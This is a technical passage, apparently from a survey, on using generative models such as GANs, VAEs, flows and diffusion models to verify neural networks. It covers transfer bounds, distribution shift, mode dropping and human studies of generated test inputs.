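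The four bounds give very different results for the shifted line, where the true violation probability is 7.4%.

| Measure of closeness | Upper bound on the real violation probability |
|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 100% |
| Frequency ratio and missing share | 100% |
| Wasserstein distance, with γ = 1 | 30% |
| Proof within r = 0.1 of the generated points | 7.6% |

In the last row, R contains all z above −1.43, because every point within 0.1 of the corresponding part of the line is safe. The guarantee does not cover real inputs from latent numbers below −1.43, which have a probability of 7.6%.

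### PAC-Bayesian bounds for trained generators

The Wasserstein bound requires a value for W, and for some generators there are theorems that provide an upper limit. They come from PAC-Bayesian theory, a branch of statistics that uses a model's results on a sample to bound its results on new data, with high probability. Mbacke, Clerc and Germain (2023), in *Statistical Guarantees for Variational Autoencoders using PAC-Bayesian Theory*, prove such a limit for VAEs. With probability at least 1 − α over a sample of n real inputs,

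$$W \leq \bar{e} + \frac{n\bar{K} + \log(1/\alpha)}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda\Delta^2}{8n} + K_G\,\bar{c}.$$

Here ē is the average distance between an input and its reconstruction, and K̄ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the encoder's output and the latent prior. Both appear, in slightly different form, in a VAE's training objective. Δ is the largest possible distance between two inputs, and λ is a positive number the user chooses. In the last term, K_G is the decoder's Lipschitz constant, and c̄ is another average distance between the encoder's output and the latent prior.

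A calculation that is not in the paper shows that this limit is too large to be useful for most images. For any λ, the terms nK̄/λ and λΔ²/(8n) add up to at least Δ√(K̄/2). If K̄ is 2 or more, the limit on W is therefore at least Δ, which is the largest value W can have. A latent code that reliably shows which of ten equally common digits an image contains needs a K̄ of at least ln 10 ≈ 2.3, so the theorem gives no information about a digit VAE whose codes distinguish the ten digits.

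More data don't help, because n does not appear in Δ√(K̄/2). Mbacke and colleagues mention a convergence rate of 1/√n when λ is about √n, but the term nK̄/λ then grows in proportion to √n unless K̄ shrinks. A second version of their theorem replaces Δ with a constant that describes how the real data arise from a Gaussian distribution. That constant could be much smaller than Δ, but nobody knows its value for real photographs.

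Mbacke and colleagues' bound on the Wasserstein distance is also loose because their proof pairs real inputs with reconstructed ones at random instead of finding the best pairing. Even for a perfect generator, the bound would therefore be at least as large as the average distance between two unrelated inputs.

Their experiments evaluate a related bound, on the reconstruction error, for two sets of points in the plane, one forming two clusters and the other a ring. The lowest bounds were 13.5 for the clusters and 19.7 for the ring, while the measured errors at those settings were 0.27 and 0.75. The figures in the paper imply that no two points are more than about 2.7 apart in the first set and 3.8 in the second, so the bounds are about five times the largest possible distance. Adding up the terms that also appear in the limit on W (again a calculation not in the paper) gives at least 2.9 and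 4.5 even without the last term, so these limits also exceed the largest possible distance.

An earlier paper by the same group covers two kinds of GAN, and Mbacke and colleagues note that one of them required adding randomness to the generator's parameters. The paper's numerical tests gave informative values, but only on synthetic data, so they don't provide a usable W for a generator of camera images.

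### The same data could test the network directly

The strongest objection to transfer bounds is that they require data that could be used to test the network directly, without a generator. The VAE theorem holds for a decoder fixed in advance. Mbacke and colleagues point out that users therefore have to evaluate the bound on samples that were not used in training. They set aside 20,000 such samples for each of their two datasets. If an engineer ran the network on 20,000 held-out photographs and found no violations, they could conclude with 95% confidence that the probability of a violation on real inputs is at most 0.015%, without needing a Wasserstein distance or a Lipschitz constant.

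Direct testing also gives a bound at least as tight as the one based on neighbourhoods. If the proof is correct, every photograph within r of a generated image passes the test, so the sample can't contain more violations than photographs farther away than r. In the example with 3,000 photographs, 10 were farther away, which gave a bound of 0.57%. If the network also handles those 10 correctly, direct testing gives a bound of 0.1%.

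Every other method of checking closeness has the same limit unless it makes further assumptions. Suppose a rare kind of image makes up 3/n of the data distribution and always causes a violation. A sample of n photographs has about a 5% chance of containing no such images. If it contains none, nothing computed from the sample can rule them out with more than 95% confidence, however good the generator is. For n = 3,000, their share is 0.1%, which is the same as the bound from testing the network directly on the photographs and finding no violations.

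One reply is that testing a classifier requires labels, which are expensive when a specialist has to read each medical scan, but measuring closeness doesn't. A camera that records 20 images a second collects three million unlabelled images in 42 hours. If the images were independent, they could support a bound of one in a million, but successive frames are not independent. The reply also assumes that a real image has the same label as the generated image near it. If a real 8 lay close to a generated 3, it would count as covered, and the proof would guarantee that the network labels it a 3. The reply doesn't apply to properties like the drone's steering limits, because engineers can check those on unlabelled images without a generator.

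Engineers can also reuse a measurement of closeness. The share of photographs out of reach depends on the generator, the region R and the radius r, but not on the network under test. If engineers fix all three before the measurement, the result applies to every network that later passes the proof, even if its designers have seen the photographs. Direct testing would require a correction for reusing the photographs. The correction is modest for 20 networks chosen in advance, because establishing the same 0.1% bound for all of them takes about 6,000 photographs without a violation, compared with 3,000 for one network. Reusing the closeness measurement helps more when engineers keep retraining a network in response to its test results.

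A proof covers generated images that no test includes, and possibly a neighbourhood around each. This matters when an adversary can choose the image, because they can search for one that causes a failure even if the average failure rate is low. Engineers can prove robustness to small pixel changes around held-out photographs without a generator, but a generator adds coverage of larger changes, such as a different camera angle, to the extent that it has learned them.

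Counterexamples are useful without a transfer bound, because an engineer can judge each image directly. Toledo and colleagues note that even imprecise generators can be valuable for finding counterexamples.

It is much harder to interpret a result when no counterexamples are found. For some properties, Toledo and colleagues found counterexamples only without the generator, and they argue that these are probably invalid because they lie outside the data distribution. That may well be true of the noise images they found. But a two-dimensional decoder can't produce many real items of clothing, so attaching it would also hide failures on those items. Telling the two cases apart requires looking at the images.

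### When conditions of use change

The data distribution in these bounds is that of inputs in use, but held-out photographs usually come from the same collection as the training images. If the network later operates in another season, with a new camera or at a different airport, the bounds must also account for the gap between those photographs and the inputs in use.

If conditions change after the data are collected, ε increases by at most the total variation distance between the old and new image distributions. Suppose ε is 0.01 for the original conditions, and wet runways then go from 1% of images to 20%. If nothing else changes, the distance between the two distributions is 0.19, so the real violation probability in use is at most p + 0.20. The same rule holds for Wasserstein distances.

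The bound based on frequencies is tighter here. If no kind of image becomes more than k times as frequent and a share s of images is entirely new, then

$$P_{\mathrm{use}}(V) \leq k(wp + m) + s.$$

In the runway example, k is 20 and s is 0. With w = 5, p = 10⁻⁶ and m = 0.1%, the bound rises from 0.1% to 2%. This is the worst case, in which all the images that the generator misses become 20 times as common. It is plausible because a generator can easily fail to learn a condition that is rare in the training data.

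Fijalkow and Gupta's GANs can simulate such a change, although their paper was not studying one. Their small classifier had an error rate of 1.1% with the GAN trained on standard digits and 7.2% with the GAN trained on both standard and transformed digits. Training the same architecture on transformed digits reduced the 7.2% to 4.8% but raised the 1.1% to 2.2%.

A direct test has the same weakness, because photographs taken in summer don't show how the network behaves in snow. A generator can make it easier to update the guarantee for new conditions. For example, if it already produces wet runways but too rarely, reweighting the verified latent boxes is enough. The bound based on neighbourhoods only requires measuring the distances again on photographs from the new conditions. If 100 independent photographs are all within r of a generated image, then with 95% confidence at most 3% of images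 in those conditions are farther than r from every generated image.

Engineers could also run the distance check during operation. Whenever a search finds a latent vector in R whose image is within r of the current camera image, the proof guarantees the property for the camera image, whatever distribution it came from. When the search fails, the system could hand control to a human or a simpler backup. The search would have to finish before the next image arrives. For a classifier, the guarantee again depends on nearby images having the same label. If the property is a limit on the steering angle, checking the angle itself would be much simpler.

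## How far real generators depart from the data

The transfer bounds depend on how much a generator distorts the data, which can happen in three ways. The generator can produce invalid outputs, which have no correct label or could not occur in use. It can have support gaps, meaning real inputs that it never or almost never produces. Or it can produce every kind of input, but with the wrong frequencies.

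Suppose 10% of real images show snow, and a network fails on 20% of snowy images and 1% of all others. Its real violation probability is 2.9%. A generator with a single fault would give a different figure:

| Generator | Measured violation probability |
|---|---|
| Perfect | 2.9% |
| 4% nonsense, all counted as violations | 6.8% |
| 4% nonsense, all counted as correct | 2.8% |
| Never produces snow | 1.0% |
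| Produces snow in 2% of images | 1.4% |
| Produces snow in 30% of images | 6.7% |

Invalid outputs mostly create false violations. If the generator can't produce some real inputs, verification misses any violations on them. Wrong frequencies can raise or lower the estimated failure rate. These errors can also cancel out. For example, if a generator never produces snow but turns 2% of latent vectors into nonsense that counts as a violation, the estimate is 3.0%, which is almost the real value. A plausible overall failure rate is therefore weak evidence that the generator matches the data.

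### Generated digits

Fijalkow and Gupta's experiments show how hard it is to tell these faults apart. Their smallest classifier trained on standard digits correctly classified 99.79% of real test digits, 98.89% of digits from the GAN trained only on standard digits, and 92.82% of digits from the GAN also trained on transformed digits. The drop to 92.82% probably comes mostly from the wider range of digits, but the drop to 98.89% could come from bad images or from a different mix of easy and hard ones. Two GANs trained on disjoint data gave similar results, so the choice of training images is unlikely to explain it.

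The five people who judged 100 generated digits identified 96 correctly. Fijalkow and Gupta don't specify which GAN produced those digits. If it was the first, about 4% of its images were faulty, yet the classifier failed on only 1.1%, so it must have given most of the faulty images the label that the GAN was supposed to produce. This is plausible because the classifier and the GAN learned from the same digits. Most of the faulty images would then have counted as successes and created no false violations.

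Four in 100 comes from a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from 1.1% to 9.9%. The two rates could therefore be equal for the smallest classifier. But another network, trained with defensive distillation, failed on only 0.36% of the first GAN's digits, which is below the interval.

The distilled network failed on 0.83% of real test digits, a higher rate than on generated ones. Perhaps the GAN produces too few of the awkward digits that people write. But the other seven classifiers did worse on generated digits than on real ones, so this explanation is far from certain.

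### How many apparent failures are real

Larger human studies come from software testing, where test generators search for images that a classifier gets wrong. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) had 220 people judge the validity of images from five such tools. Each tool started from an image with a known label and altered it until the classifier's answer changed. Two people judged each result, and Riccio and Tonella discarded any image the two disagreed on.

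In the table, the first figure is the share of images that people recognised as belonging to the task. The second is the share of those images that still showed the original class.

| How the tool changes an image | Handwritten digits | House numbers | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel by pixel (two tools) | 81–100%, 92–99% | 77–96%, 50–79% | 90–100%, 94–95% |
| Through a VAE or GAN (two tools) | 99–100%, 54–58% | 81–90%, 9–46% | 60–100%, 83–100% |
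| Through a drawing made of curves (one tool) | 100%, 93% | 61%, 9% | not tested |

The VAE and GAN tools almost always produced images that looked like digits, but often not the intended digit. In those cases the classifier's new answer may well have been correct. The results for photographs are less reliable because each tool produced only 20, and the 60% is based on the ten images on which both people agreed.

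Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, added diffusion models and used the same search with every generator. It repeatedly mutated and recombined latent vectors, keeping those that most reduced the classifier's lead for the correct class. Again two people judged each image, with 364 participants in total. Dividing the number of images that people judged valid and correctly labelled by the number of apparent failures gives the share that were real errors. These are the results for the larger of two mutation sizes:

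| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 36% | 44% | 14% |
| House numbers | 12% | 18% | 4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 7% | 43% |
| Teddy bears | 64% | 27% | 53% |
| Pizzas | 60% | 44% | 86% |

The diffusion model was Stable Diffusion, a large text-to-image model that Maryam and colleagues fine-tuned for each task. It did best on CIFAR-10 and pizzas, and worst on both kinds of digit. The VAE's good results come from only 14 images for teddy bears and 25 for pizzas.

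The search method matters as well as the generator. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) compared two tools built on diffusion models with one built on a GAN. All three started from generated images of objects from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Raters said the original object was still present in 79% of images from one diffusion tool, 46% from the other and 29% from the GAN tool. The gap between the two diffusion tools was larger than the gap between the weaker one and the GAN tool. The study had only 20 usable responses, and agreement among the raters was modest.

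These percentages describe images found by searching for disagreements between the classifier and the intended label, not random draws. Such a search favours images with the wrong label. Suppose 1% of a generator's images show the wrong class and the classifier classifies them correctly, while it misclassifies another 0.2% that show the right class. Five out of six apparent failures are then false, even though 99% of the images show the right class. The studies therefore show how much checking a list of counterexamples needs, but their percentages can't be used to correct a violation probability.

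### Automatic validity checks

Asking people to judge whether images are valid is slow, so Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) used a VAE instead in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*. They trained it on the same data as the classifier, computed how probable each image was under its own reconstruction, and counted images below a threshold as invalid. They set the threshold using a second dataset as examples of invalid images, such as clothing for a digit classifier. The check wrongly rejected 0.3% of real digits and wrongly accepted 1.4% of the clothing images. For house numbers, with CIFAR-10 as the invalid examples, the error rates were 2.4% and 6.2%.

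The check is less reliable on images that are neither normal nor completely foreign. DLFuzz, one of the pixel-changing tools, adds slight noise to a digit. The VAE rejected between 36% and 46% of the resulting images for three of four classifiers, and less than 1% for the fourth. PixelCNN++, a model that predicts each pixel from the previous ones, rejected every DLFuzz digit when Dola and colleagues used it in place of the VAE. People in Riccio and Tonella's study accepted every DLFuzz digit they agreed on. Both automatic checks in that study made the opposite error on photographs, accepting all of them, including six that people said showed no real object.

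An engineer could use such a check to remove invalid outputs before computing a violation probability. But the check also rejects some real inputs, adding them to the support gap. Losing 2.4% of real house numbers would be worse for a transfer bound than keeping 2.4% of nonsense. Dola and colleagues sketch a design that could avoid this problem, in which the check also runs in front of the network during use and the system returns an error for any input the check rejects. The network then never acts on inputs that the analysis excluded, although the system still needs a safe way to respond to the error.

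### Dropped modes in GANs

A mode is a cluster of similar data, such as night scenes or sevens with a crossbar. GANs often drop modes because the training objective barely penalises the omission. With a perfect discriminator, the value of the GAN game ranges from −2 ln 2, when the generated distribution matches the data, to 0, when the two don't overlap. If the generator omits a share m of the data and reproduces the rest perfectly, the value rises by about m ln 2, or m/2 of that range. Omitting a mode that makes up one image in a thousand therefore raises the value by only about 1/2,000 of the range. Training also uses small batches, and a batch of 64 real images has only a 6% chance of including one from that mode.

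Arora and Zhang (2017) proposed a test, based on the birthday paradox, for whether a generator has lost variety. In a group of 23 people, two probably share one of the 365 possible birthdays. Similarly, if a generator produces N different images equally often, about 1.2√N draws give an even chance of a duplicate. The tester draws a batch, has a program find the most similar pairs, and checks by eye whether any pair is nearly identical. For one GAN trained on celebrity faces, duplicates appeared in about half of all batches of 400. That suggests the GAN can produce around 115,000 distinct faces, compared with roughly 200,000 in the training set.

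The estimate assumes that all the images are equally common. A generator that produces one face 10% of the time will probably repeat it within 17 draws, however varied its other faces are. More importantly for verification, a generator can pass the test and still have a large support gap. For example, a generator that produces endless different daytime scenes but no night scenes will never show a duplicate.

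### Where a VAE's codes lie

A VAE learns to decode the latent vectors that its encoder produces, but sampling draws latent vectors from the prior. If these distributions differ, the decoder receives vectors on which it had little training. Let q(z) be the distribution of codes over all training images. The average penalty in the VAE's objective splits into two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z))\big] = I(x;z) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

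The mutual information I(x; z) measures how much information a code contains about its image. The other term in the penalty measures the mismatch between the codes and the prior. Reducing the penalty to zero would remove the mismatch but also make the codes useless for reconstruction, so training balances the penalty against reconstruction quality.

For example, suppose a VAE has one latent variable and encodes two equally common kinds of image, with codes centred on −1.5 and 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 around each centre. Only 2.3% of codes lie between −0.5 and 0.5, but 38% of draws from a standard Gaussian prior do. More than a third of generated images therefore come from a region where the decoder had almost no training, and many may be meaningless blends. The mismatch is reversed beyond ±2, so a proof over the interval from −2 to 2 covers more than 95% of draws from the prior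 but misses 16% of encoded real images.

Engineers can measure this mismatch by encoding held-out images and counting how many codes fall inside the verified region. They can also fit a new latent distribution to the codes and recompute the violation probability from the boxes the verifier has already decided. This corrects how often each code is expected to occur, but it doesn't help with images the decoder can't produce.

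To get the starting images for their study, Maryam and colleagues encoded 100 real test images with each VAE, decoded them, and checked whether the classifier still recognised the result. It recognised 99 handwritten digits, 66 house numbers, 39 CIFAR-10 images, 25 pizzas and 14 teddy bears. The classifiers' reported accuracies on the original collections ranged from 99% for handwritten digits to 75% for ImageNet, so most of the loss on harder images comes from the VAE. In *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators*, Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2025) could not adapt the VAE in one of the testing tools to ImageNet.

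### Disconnected data and continuous generators

A generator network is continuous, so changing the latent vector z gradually changes the image gradually. Because a Gaussian latent space has no gaps, the set of generated images is connected, but the set of real images may not be. For example, if every real seven has either a complete crossbar or none, a generator that produces both kinds must also produce images in between.

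The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a minimum for the share of these in-between images. Suppose two groups of images are at least D apart, and the generator's output changes by at most K per unit of latent distance. The latent vectors for the two groups are then at least D/K apart. If the generator gives one group probability b, the share of images belonging to neither group is at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(b) + D/K\big) - b.$$

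With D/K = 0.1 and two equally common groups, at least 4% of generated images fall between the groups. If one group has a probability of 0.1%, the minimum drops to 0.04% of all images, which is still 39% as large as the rare group. Dropping the rare group avoids these images but leaves a support gap. A larger K also reduces them, but it makes the generator steeper and the verifier's bounds harder to tighten.

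Fijalkow and Gupta trained a separate generator for each class, so no generator has to produce images between a 3 and an 8. But the generator for 7s is still continuous, so it has to produce images between different styles of 7. Diffusion models with a deterministic sampler are also continuous, so they have to produce in-between images too.

Normalizing flows can't split the latent space into separate pieces either. A standard flow can stretch the space between two groups until its density is very low, though never zero. VeriFlow can't do this because its stretching factor is constant. Its upper density level sets are L1 balls mapped through the flow, so each is connected. If a level set contains two separate kinds of real image, it also contains a path of images between them, all with density above the threshold. The region around this path can be so thin that random samples rarely land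 there, but a proof over the level set has to cover it.

### Fewer bad images, less variety

GAN users often suppress bad images by truncation, which pulls each latent code w towards the average code w̄:

$$w' = \bar w + \psi\,(w - \bar w), \qquad 0 < \psi \leq 1.$$

Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, measured the effect on images near a classifier's decision boundary. They collected 25 such images per setting and had people judge whether each was valid. They measured variety as the average perceptual distance between the valid images.

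| Images | Valid, no truncation | Valid, ψ = 0.6 | Variety, no truncation | Variety, ψ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 44% | 80% | 0.194 | 0.152 |
| Clothing | 92% | 96% | 0.240 | 0.166 |
| CIFAR-10 | 52% | 68% | 0.424 | 0.383 |

The validity figures differ by only one image for clothing and four for CIFAR-10, so they are weak evidence on their own. An adaptive version, which lowers ψ in small steps until an image passes an automatic check, improved both validity and variety on handwritten digits but did slightly worse on both for clothing.

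Shrinking the latent region in a proof involves the same trade-off. Katz and colleagues cut off the edges of their runway generator's latent space, which removed invalid outputs from the proof but also any real views that only the edges could produce.

### Precision and recall

Two common scores, precision and recall, measure invalid outputs and support gaps respectively. Precision is the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall is the share of real images that resemble generated ones. A pretrained network first turns a sample of real images and a sample of generated images into feature vectors. For precision, each real vector is the centre of a ball that reaches to, for example, its third-nearest real neighbour. A generated image counts as realistic if its vector falls inside any of these balls. Recall uses balls around the generated vectors and counts the real images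 whose vectors fall inside them.

A generator with high recall can still miss rare failures. If recall is 99.9% on 10,000 real images, the generator misses ten of them, and these could be all the images of one dangerous condition. A network that always fails in that condition has a violation probability of about 0.1% on real images, even if it never fails on a generated one. With perfect recall on the same sample, the generator could still miss up to 0.03% of the real distribution, at 95% confidence.

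The balls are also largest where images are sparse. If a sample contains only three generated snow scenes, the third-nearest neighbour of each is an image without snow. Each ball then extends to the ordinary images and may cover unusual real photographs unlike anything the generator can produce. Recall also barely reflects how often each kind of image occurs. If night scenes make up 10% of real images but only 0.1% of generated ones, a sample of 10,000 generated images still contains about ten, and their balls may cover most real night scenes. But night scenes are 100 times as frequent among real images, which loosens the transfer bound by the same factor.

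The Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures the difference between real and generated images as a single number, by comparing the mean and covariance of their feature vectors. In *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, FID tracked human ratings of realism across settings of one tool, with a rank correlation of 0.82, which supports using it to choose settings. However, a good FID doesn't rule out a support gap, because a rare group of images has little influence on the mean or covariance.

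### Are rare, dangerous inputs the likeliest to be missing?

A generator can easily miss rare conditions. If a condition occurs in one image out of 10,000, a training set of 10,000 independent images has a 37% chance of not containing it. Even when the condition is present, the GAN objective hardly penalises leaving it out, and continuity makes a small isolated group hard to reproduce. The network under test often learns from the same images as the generator, as in Maryam and colleagues' study, so it may be least reliable on the inputs that the generator can't produce. Fijalkow and Gupta's results fit this pattern. Their smallest classifier did much worse with the GAN that was also trained on transformed digits, and tests with only the standard GAN would have given little sign of this weakness.

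Maryam and colleagues' ImageNet classifier recognised 99 of 100 pizzas generated at random by a GAN, although its reported accuracy over all classes is 75%. This may be because the generator produces mostly typical pizzas, or because pizza is an easy class.

Training penalises VAEs and flows more strongly than GANs for missing rare training images. It maximises their average log-density or a lower bound on it, and the penalty grows without limit as the density of an image approaches zero. If a flow gives one training image in a thousand a density e¹⁰⁰⁰ times too low, the average log-density falls by 1. This only helps with conditions that appear in the training set, and a decoder that produces blurry images may still render them badly.

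Generators can also miss common inputs. One of the runway generators that Katz and colleagues examined seemed to produce only views between the dashes of the centre line, even though an aircraft passes those dashes constantly. Generators can still produce difficult images. Of the 73 apparent failures that Maryam and colleagues found with the diffusion model for pizzas, people confirmed 63 as recognisable pizzas that the classifier got wrong. But this result doesn't show that the generator covers the rare conditions that matter for a vehicle.

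All of this evidence is indirect, because none of these experiments measured how coverage changes with the frequency of an input. Engineers can measure coverage of a known condition by collecting photographs of it and computing recall on those alone, but they can't collect photographs of conditions that nobody has thought of.
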